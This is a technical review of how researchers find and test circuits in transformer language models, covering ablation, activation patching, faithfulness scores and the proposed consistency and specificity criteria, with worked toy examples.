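# Consistency and Specificity as Criteria for Mechanistic Claims about Neural Networks

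## How circuits are found, and the tests of necessity and sufficiency

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. In much of this work on language models, researchers pick a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, find a small set of parts, called a circuit, and conclude that the model uses the circuit to produce the behaviour. They usually support this conclusion with two tests. They remove the circuit to see whether the behaviour breaks (necessity), and they disable everything else to see whether the behaviour survives (sufficiency). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposed two further criteria: consistency, the degree to which the same parts recur across examples of one task, and specificity, the degree to which a circuit matters for its own task and not for others. Whether these criteria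 are needed depends on how much the older tests can establish, which in turn depends on how researchers find circuits.

### A model as a graph of parts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer until the last one yields a prediction of the next token. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors write "feed-forward layer") transforms the vector at each position separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ as

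$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $f$ that of the MLP block. Researchers call the running sum $h$ the residual stream. An MLP block in turn consists of thousands of neurons, each of which holds a single number per token.

Since every layer only adds to the stream, whatever a part writes there stays available to all later parts. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph in which the parts are nodes and an edge runs from each part to every later part that can read its output. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, has 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A circuit is a small subgraph that supposedly produces one behaviour. Most circuits consist of components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but researchers also build them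 from single neurons, individual edges or learned features, which are directions in the model's activity extracted by a second network. The size of these units is the circuit's granularity.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of prompts. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads and gave most of them a role in a short algorithm. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others carry that information to the final position, where it steers a group of "name mover" heads away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name into the output. The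 paper reports the circuit's size as 1.1 per cent of the model, but that figure counts each head separately at each token position. Counted as whole heads, the circuit is 26 out of 144, or 18 per cent. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running when they studied the circuit, but the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, so it needs more than the 26 heads.

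Finding a circuit's parts and explaining what they do are separate tasks. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), who built an AI agent to do the second, note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that most automation so far has focused on the first. The tests of necessity and sufficiency also apply only to the first, so a circuit can pass both while nobody knows what its parts do.

### Ablation, patching and attribution

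To learn whether a part matters, researchers ablate it by running the model with the part's output replaced by something uninformative. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it may be a very unusual output for that part, and later parts may rely on the usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the part's average output over a reference set of prompts. Averaging keeps what is the same on every prompt (that the head is passing on a name) and removes what varies (which name), so the choice of reference set determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. Resample ablation uses the part's output on one other prompt, and optimal ablation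 uses a constant optimised to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

The choice of ablation affects the findings. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a different ablation changed both which parts looked important and how faithful a circuit seemed. It treats each replacement as a dose and compares the doses from zero and mean ablation with the range in which the model normally operates.

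Activation patching, like resample ablation, uses a pair of prompts. A clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt resembles it but does not call for the same answer. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues corrupt the sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally good answers. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the output of each part, then runs it on the clean prompt while overwriting one part's output with the saved version. The researcher then measures how far the answer has moved, usually with the logit difference, which is the score the model gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". On IOI prompts, this difference averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small.

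Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to corrupt the IOI sentence. If the two names keep their places but swap roles, so that Mary does the giving, patching finds the components that carry the identity or position of the right answer. A component that only signals that the next word should be a name behaves the same on both prompts, so patching misses it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, conclude that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one, which is easier than producing the right name.

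Researchers can patch in either direction. Putting corrupted outputs into a clean run ("noising") shows which parts the behaviour needs, and putting clean outputs into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which parts are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a part C responds only when both A and B are active, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but restoring A achieves nothing while B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring either one works, and corrupting only one does nothing. A search in one direction can therefore miss half of a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that in the first case a greedy search by denoising recovers at most one of A and B. Denoising also tends to single out late parts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model in which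 a head copies "Nobel" forward and a neuron then turns "Nobel" and "Peace" into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its clean output was computed using the head's clean output.

Patching each part in its own run is slow in a large model, so most recent work estimates all the effects at once from gradients. An attribution score multiplies the change in a part's output between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the answer to that output. A single gradient can mislead here: the answer may be locally flat at the clean prompt even though a larger change in the part would move it a lot. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method of Hanna and colleagues, therefore averages the gradient over several points on the path between the prompts. In the version that Li and Subramani apply to whole parts, the score of part $c$ is

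$$\text{score}(c) = \Delta_c \cdot \frac{g_c(z_1) + g_c(z_2) + \dots + g_c(z_m)}{m},$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the part's output on the corrupted prompt minus its output on the clean one, and $z_1$ to $z_m$ are evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two prompts as the model first encodes them. The gradient $g_c(z_k)$ says how strongly the measure of the answer responds to the part's output at point $z_k$. Both papers use five points. The highest-scoring parts or edges become the circuit. Such a circuit still has to pass tests with real ablations, and resemblance to a known circuit is no substitute. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with the cruder single-gradient method and found that circuits from both shared most of their parts with reference circuits, yet on many tasks the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better.

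### Putting numbers on necessity and sufficiency

Removing almost any large set of parts does some damage, simply because the model has less left to compute with. Li and Subramani therefore compare the circuit with a matched control, a random set from outside the circuit that has the same number of parts of each type. Let $\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)$ be the intact model's accuracy on the task, $\mathrm{acc}(S)$ its accuracy after ablation of the circuit $S$, and $\mathrm{acc}(R)$ its accuracy after ablation of the control $R$. Then

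$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R) - \mathrm{acc}(S)}{\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)}.$$

A positive value means that ablating the circuit harms performance more than ablating the control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines necessity without a control, as the accuracy that remains after the circuit's edges are ablated, so lower values indicate greater necessity.

For sufficiency, the researcher keeps the circuit running and ablates everything outside it. The usual summary is the faithfulness score, which Mueller and colleagues define as

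$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(N)$ is the full model's logit difference, $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit running, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference with every part ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated baseline. The score can exceed 1 because some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit difference on IOI, and a circuit without them may do better at the task than the full model. Mueller and colleagues think that the literature has used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the parts that help with a task, in which case a higher score is better. The other is to find the model's whole algorithm, including the parts that hurt performance, in which case the distance from 1 matters. They measure both the score and its distance from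 1 over a range of circuit sizes and report them separately.

The result also depends on how strictly the test isolates the circuit. If the circuit is a set of edges, the strict procedure corrupts every edge outside it. A looser procedure lets a part of the network send its clean output along all of its edges if any of them is in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats the strict version as primary and uses the loose one to show how much a circuit's apparent accuracy depends on the evaluation.

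An invented model makes the arithmetic concrete. It has ten parts, $a$ to $j$, and an accuracy of 0.90 on task 1. A researcher proposes the circuit $\{a,b,c,d\}$. Removing these four parts leaves an accuracy of 0.20, while removing a matched random set leaves 0.80. The circuit's necessity is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.20}{0.90} = 0.67.$$

With $e$ to $j$ ablated, the circuit alone scores 0.85. If the model guesses and gets 0.10 when all ten parts are ablated, the faithfulness score, using accuracy instead of the logit difference, is $(0.85 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.94$.

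Real circuits seldom do this well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, observes that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. (At four parts out of ten, the invented circuit is hardly sparse either.)

### Earlier criteria

The current tests come from three criteria that Wang and colleagues set for their IOI circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference when only the parts in $X$ are running.

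- Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small.
- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under further damage: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- Minimality requires every part $v$ of the circuit to make a difference in some setting: there should be a subset $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

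The completeness test detects duplicate mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. If a model runs two copies of a mechanism in parallel and the researcher has found only one, a circuit made of that copy is perfectly faithful. But if that copy is removed from both the model and the circuit, the model can still perform the task using the other copy, while the circuit cannot.

The IOI circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which is 87 per cent of the model's performance. For each head in the circuit, there was some setting in which removing it changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original. The circuit did less well on completeness. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a greedy search found subsets with a gap as large as 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference. Wang and colleagues reported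 that they could not interpret most of these subsets.

The formulas also have quirks. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván pointed out that completeness includes faithfulness as a special case (when $K$ is empty), so an unfaithful circuit is also incomplete. They also showed that the minimality test, which checks parts one at a time, misses unnecessary parts that cancel each other out. In their example, part A performs the task alone, while two other parts always output +1 and −1. Removing either of these two changes the sum, so all three parts together count as a minimal circuit. If the two constant parts are merged into one unit, the circuit is no longer minimal, although it still performs the same computation.

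Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The three strict tests are equivalence, independence and minimality. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores be statistically independent of the intact model's scores. Minimality requires each edge of the circuit to matter more than an edge from a random path added to the circuit. Two looser tests compare the circuit with random circuits. Sufficiency requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of them, and partial necessity requires that removing it do more damage than removing a random circuit in at least 90 per cent of comparisons.

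Shi and colleagues ran the tests on six published circuits. The two synthetic ones, whose designers had compiled a known program into a transformer, passed the three strict tests of equivalence, independence and minimality. None of the four circuits from trained models passed equivalence. An induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python docstrings passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year failed all three. About a fifth of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

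The four circuits looked better on the looser tests. Removing any of them did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model, a comparison close to Li and Subramani's matched control. But when Shi and colleagues ablated with corrupted prompts, ablating the entire model reduced performance on IOI and the later-year task less than ablating the circuit alone. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

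### From two good scores to a mechanism

Suppose that a circuit does pass. The conclusion that papers tend to draw, or that readers draw for them, is that the circuit is the mechanism by which the model performs the task. For the invented circuit the full argument would run like this:

1. Ablating $\{a,b,c,d\}$ damages task 1 far more than ablating a matched control does.
2. On its own, $\{a,b,c,d\}$ scores nearly as well on task 1 as the whole model.
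3. Parts whose removal damages task 1 do work that belongs to task 1.
4. The effect of removing a part shows what it contributes in the intact model.
5. A circuit that matches the model's score computes what the model computes.
6. So $\{a,b,c,d\}$ is the mechanism of task 1.

Experiments supply the first two premises. The other three are assumptions, and there are real or plausible cases against each.

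If removing a part damages a task, that is only weak evidence that the part is specific to the task. Li and Subramani point out that a part may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case it explains little about how the model does that one. The first-layer MLP block in GPT-2 small may be an example. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do IOI after losing any single MLP block except that one. The block is necessary for IOI, but it may have nothing to do with indirect objects and may simply put every token into a form that later parts can use. A matched control does not settle the matter, because a random set will often consist of parts that matter little for any task, and removing general-purpose parts would easily do more damage. A sufficiency test does not settle it either, because a circuit that runs alone has to include whatever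 the model needs to do anything at all. If $a$ and $b$ are parts of that sort, a researcher who studied task 2 or task 3 would find them again and could report them each time as part of a necessary and sufficient circuit. To tell whether parts are specific to one task, researchers also need to measure how removing them affects other tasks.

Removing a component may not reveal its normal contribution, because other components can compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads together, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which normally do little of this work, had started copying the name instead. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Dropout cannot be the only cause, because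 *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found one attention layer compensating for the loss of another in models trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for single heads across the whole range of text on which the models had trained, though the repair was imperfect and noisy. Heimersheim and Nanda find this imperfection somewhat reassuring. In the Hydra paper, the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so removing a component usually still has a visible effect, though one that greatly understates the component's importance.

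In the invented model, suppose that $e$ takes over when $d$ is gone, so that removing the circuit leaves an accuracy of 0.70 instead of 0.20. Necessity drops to $(0.80 - 0.70)/0.90 = 0.11$. A researcher would probably discard the circuit, although the intact model uses it on every prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such backups by removing the main circuit first, seeing which previously weak parts have become important, and adding them to the account. It argues that an explanation of a self-repairing model has to cover how other parts take over when a circuit fails. Backups are not everywhere, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits that track whether a noun is animate, repeated the search on what was left of four models, and found almost nothing. That counts against a second compact circuit, though the search could have missed a backup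 spread thinly over many edges.

Interventions can also make a part seem more important than it is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changes the model's answer by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. The patched direction combines one element that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with another that can affect the output but is normally inactive.

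A circuit can score about as well as the model without performing the same computation. In the invented example, the model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly and the circuit answers 85. One circuit with that score might repeat all ten of the model's mistakes and add five of its own. Another might correctly answer the ten prompts the model gets wrong but miss fifteen that the model gets right. Both score 0.85, but the second disagrees with the model on a quarter of the prompts, including all ten that the model gets wrong.

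In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits gave the same answer as the full model, separating the prompts the model got right from those it got wrong. On IOI in GPT-2 small, under mean ablation, they tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit. These agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduced 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. The model made only 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit's failure to reproduce them barely affects an average over all prompts.

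Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing computation by adding heads back at particular token positions. An extension with 63 such additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on fresh prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions with the same structure never exceeded 41.3 per cent. Some of what the additions restored was related to the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues gave the added heads the content for "snack" in place of the original object, 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors turned back into correct answers. GPT-2 small's choice of name on those prompts therefore depends on the object being given, which the simple algorithm for IOI does not take into account.

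Circuits do not always reproduce a model's errors less well than its correct answers. An EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task reproduced 69.4 per cent of the model's errors and 65.6 per cent of its correct answers. Elsewhere, some of the gap arises because models tend to err when two answers score almost the same, and a slight difference between circuit and model is then enough to change the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, the gap shrank in several tests on multiple-choice science questions, though it persisted in every IOI configuration they reported. Giving errors half the total weight during the search for a circuit raised agreement on them from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. The detailed case study covers only one circuit, so it is unclear how often a modest extension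 would repair others. A circuit could in principle reproduce every error through a different mechanism from the model's, which is presumably why Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary test but do not call it sufficient.

Even for a circuit with no such faults, these tests would not justify calling it "the mechanism". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that ablating a circuit supports a claim about what that intervention does on the tested prompts, but is not enough to single out one location for the behaviour. Several different circuits may each suffice for the same task, and one circuit may merge two mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Necessity and sufficiency are averaged over prompts, so they cannot distinguish these cases. If $a$ and $b$ handled half of the prompts for task 1, and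 $c$ and $d$ handled the other half, $\{a,b,c,d\}$ could still score 0.67 and 0.94.

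## Consistency: whether the same parts recur across examples of a task

In that last case, where the model used one pair of parts on some prompts and the other pair on the rest, the circuit scored well on average but did not describe what the model did on any single prompt. An averaged circuit can describe individual examples only if the model uses largely the same parts on each of them, and consistency measures whether it does.

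The usual discovery methods return one circuit however many the model uses. As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, these methods score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset and keep the top edges. To test the consequences, Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks, arithmetic and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and has to recall what one box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each task's own circuit failed on the other task, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as the arithmetic circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. Of its edges, 28 per cent belonged to both tasks' circuits, 15 per cent only to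 the arithmetic circuit and 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would have reported one faithful circuit for it.

One response is to explain each answer separately instead of averaging across examples. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) look for a circuit for a single prompt. They find that 1.3 per cent of a model's connections recover about 60 per cent of its performance on an average question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. But an explanation of one answer does not show that the model produces other answers in the same way, so a claim about the whole task needs further evidence.

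### Measuring reuse

Li and Subramani measure consistency in four steps:

1. Score every part on each of $n$ prompts.
2. For each prompt $i$, keep the top $K$ per cent of parts. These form the per-example circuit $C_i$.
3. Keep the parts that appear in at least $P$ per cent of the per-example circuits. These form the task circuit $S_P$.
4. For each prompt, work out the share $r_i$ of the per-example circuit that the task circuit covers, and average these shares:

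$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{n}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{number of parts in both } C_i \text{ and } S_P}{\text{number of parts in } C_i}.$$

They use 1,000 prompts per task and try values of $K$ from 1% to 30% and of $P$ from 50% to 100%. Their main results use $K=10\%$ and $P=50\%$, because at higher thresholds reuse among single neurons is zero for most models and tasks.

Suppose that four prompts for task 1 in the invented ten-part model give the circuits $\{a,b,c,d\}$, $\{a,b,c,e\}$, $\{a,b,c,f\}$ and $\{a,b,d,g\}$. Parts $a$ and $b$ appear four times, $c$ three times, $d$ twice and the others once. At $P=50\%$ the task circuit is $\{a,b,c,d\}$. This contains every part of the first circuit and three quarters of the parts in each of the others, so reuse is 81 per cent.

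Random circuits would score almost as high. Suppose each of the four circuits consists of four parts drawn at random from the ten. A part in one circuit reaches the 50 per cent threshold if it appears in at least one of the other three. Each of those contains it with probability 0.4, so the chance that at least one does is $1-0.6^3$, or 78 per cent. At $P=100\%$, all three must contain it, and the chance is $0.4^3$, or 6 per cent.

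| Threshold | Task circuit | Reuse | Expected from random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $\{a,b,c,d\}$ | 81% | 78% |
| 75% | $\{a,b,c\}$ | 69% | 35% |
| 100% | $\{a,b\}$ | 50% | 6% |

The highest score in the table is thus the weakest evidence of consistency. In general, if a random circuit contains a given part with probability $q$, expected reuse is

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n-1,\,q) \ge \lceil Pn \rceil - 1\big],$$

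where $\mathrm{Bin}(n-1,q)$ is the number of the other circuits that contain the part and the brackets around $Pn$ mean rounding up.

The formula also shows why the number of prompts matters. With two prompts and a threshold of 50 per cent, a part only has to appear once to count, so reuse is 100 per cent even if the two circuits have nothing in common. With $q=0.4$, expected reuse is still 52 per cent for ten prompts, but it drops below 4 per cent for a hundred and is negligible for a thousand. The problem at $P=100\%$ is different, because adding prompts can only remove parts from the task circuit, and a single odd prompt or badly estimated score is enough to remove one.

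Reuse scores need a baseline even with a thousand prompts, because attribution scores may favour one type of part. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads. At $K=10\%$ each per-example circuit has 24 parts, and in Li and Subramani's data 20 to 24 of them are MLP blocks, depending on the task. If each circuit kept this mix but drew its blocks and heads at random, every block would appear in more than half of the circuits and almost no head would, so reuse would equal the blocks' share of the parts, 83 to 99 per cent. Li and Subramani report 91 to 100 per cent for this model. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose circuits contain many more heads, the same calculation gives only 24 to 40 per cent. Li and Subramani compare necessity with a matched control but report reuse without one, which makes the Gemma scores hard to interpret.

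Reuse at $P=50\%$ also misses the case that motivated the criterion. If half of the prompts yield $\{a,b\}$ and half yield $\{c,d\}$, each part appears in exactly half of the circuits, so all four enter the task circuit and reuse is 100 per cent. At any higher threshold it is zero. The task circuit is twice the size of any per-example circuit, which is one warning sign. A more direct check is the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of per-example circuits (the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number found in either). Here it would be about 0.5, since half of the pairs are identical and the rest share no parts, and a plot of the individual values would show the split. For the four circuits in the table the average is 0.51, against 0.27 for random ones, so this measure distinguishes them from chance much better than reuse at 50 per cent does.

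### Properties easily mistaken for consistency

Papers use "consistent", "stable" and "robust" for several other findings, and a circuit can have one of these properties without the rest.

Stability under resampling measures whether a different sample of prompts would have produced the same averaged circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new datasets with replacement from the original prompts and repeated the circuit search on each. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A circuit could meet that threshold without being consistent across examples. If some prompts in a large dataset use $\{a,b\}$ and the rest use $\{c,d\}$, in similar numbers, nearly every resample would return the same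 four parts, though no prompt uses all four.

Low consistency calls for caution because some of the variation between per-example circuits is measurement error. In the same paper, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by intervening on it, and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean. With a fast gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation with a new scoring method, CEAP, whose overlap under resampling was at least as high as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness.

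Consistency across prompts is also separate from agreement between discovery methods. Li and Subramani ran both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. Each method found components that recurred across prompts. Yet the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A method can evidently be consistent because it tends to select the same parts each time, whether or not another method would select them.

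Parts recur across training runs if a second model, trained from a different random start, develops the same ones. This differs from recurrence across examples, because a model could use the same parts on every prompt even if no other training run produced anything like them. Recurrence across runs also needs a different measure, since head 5 of layer 3 in one run has no particular relation to head 5 of layer 3 in another. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) therefore matches heads by their patterns of attention between tokens, which can be compared across runs.

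A circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on others. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter while keeping the relation between input and answer. They then ran transfer tests on 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth. The overlap between two circuits' edges predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for the 7 that transferred in neither direction.

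### Circuit stability as a formal property

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, formally defines consistency and gives another reason to want it. A model that learns a separate algorithm for each input length must fail beyond some length because its capacity is finite, whereas a model that uses one algorithm for all lengths does not have this built-in limit.

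Sun treats a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A partition divides these pairs into groups, for example by the number of digits in an addition problem, and each group defines a subtask. Instead of choosing which edges belong to the circuit, Sun gives every edge $e$ a number, the average change in a performance measure $L$ when the model $M$ loses that edge:

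$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y) - L(M(x),y)\big].$$

The full list of these numbers is a soft circuit. To compare the soft circuits $c_s$ and $c_{s'}$ of two subtasks, Sun uses a similarity measure $K$ (unrelated to the cutoff $K$ above), in practice Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the edges in the same order. Two soft circuits are $\alpha$-equivalent if $K(c_s,c_{s'}) \ge \alpha$. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable on a task if

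$$\inf_{\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[K(c_s,c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are subtasks drawn independently, in proportion to how common they are, and the infimum picks out the least favourable partition $\mathcal{S}$ among those the researcher considers.

This definition avoids the arbitrary cutoffs $K$ and $P$ of Reuse@$P$, but it compares averages over subtasks, so it misses variation within a subtask. The result also depends on which partitions the researcher thinks of. Because the two draws are independent, they can pick the same subtask, so the expected similarity is 0.5 even when there are two equally common subtasks with entirely uncorrelated circuits.

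In his main case study, Sun split addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks, one for each pairing of lengths from one to eight digits. At $\alpha=0.6$ these fell into about five families: numbers of equal length, lengths one digit apart, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. At $\alpha=0.4$ there was only one family, so the count depends heavily on the threshold. The split between a longer first and a longer second number matched a difference in behaviour. The model got 70 per cent of problems right when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, and 47 per cent when the order was reversed. A model that made use of the fact that order doesn't matter in addition would not show this gap.

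Greater stability is not always better, however. Sun gave another model, phi-1.5, logical expressions to evaluate. Parentheses make no difference to the answer in expressions built only from "not", yet the model used significantly different soft circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40 per cent. In expressions that also contain "and", where parentheses can change the answer, the model again used different circuits but maintained its accuracy. Whether two prompts should share a circuit therefore depends on whether they require the same computation, which a consistency score cannot determine.

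### Parts that always recur

A part that is active on every input is perfectly consistent but may explain nothing about the task. Li and Subramani found three attention heads in all six of their task circuits for Llama-3.2-3B. One of these is an attention sink, a head that directs most of its attention to the start of the text regardless of what follows. It gave 76 per cent of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker and 10 per cent to the body of the prompt. In the invented model, $a$ and $b$ pass the strictest threshold and exceed chance by the most. If they do so for every other task as well, raising $P$ to find the core of the task will leave the parts that are least informative about it. A chance baseline does not filter out these parts, because they do recur more often than chance predicts.

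Parts can recur before the model can do the task. When Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training on about four trillion tokens, component reuse at $P=95\%$ peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. For most of that training, the model's accuracy on addition and on the multiple-choice tasks was near chance, so the parts that recurred early are very unlikely to have been the mechanism for solving them.

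Recurring parts may also reflect the wording that the prompts share. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with learned features in Gemma 2 2B and found 256 that appeared in at least half of the IOI prompts' circuits. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each prompt's own top tenth of features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a prompt's top tenth contains roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, but it is not needed to show that ablating the shared features left accuracy intact.

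A recurring component also does not always do the same work. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace both the components active on a prompt and the signals that pass between them, meaning the few directions in the residual stream that cause a head to attend where it does. When they gave models the IOI task in several languages, the same components recurred, but the signals were often specific to one language, a difference that a list of components would not show.

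### A real mechanism whose neurons rarely recur

Arithmetic presents the opposite difficulty. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a circuit of heads and MLP blocks in Llama3-8B with a faithfulness score of 0.96, then examined the neurons in its later blocks. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to answer correctly. Most of them followed a narrow rule. For instance, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, or when the result has a certain pattern of digits. For "226 − 68 =", several unrelated rules apply. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and their combined effect determines the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91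 per cent of the top neurons to at least one rule.

Such a mechanism would fail a consistency test at the level of neurons. If results were spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the neuron for 150 to 180 would respond to about 3 per cent of subtractions, far below any threshold Li and Subramani use. They found that few neurons recur across addition prompts. The 200 neurons per layer amount to a list of the available rules, many of which are inactive on any particular prompt.

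But the variation can be predicted from the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues used the operands and the correct result to work out which rules should apply to a problem, then ablated neurons that implement them. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. Ablating one type of rule at a time also reduced accuracy more on the prompts it covered, although the average loss was only 29 points from a starting accuracy of 95 per cent, because other rules still supported the answer. The relation between the numbers and the neurons therefore stays constant from problem to problem. Low reuse counts against a claimed mechanism only if no such relation accounts for the differences between examples.

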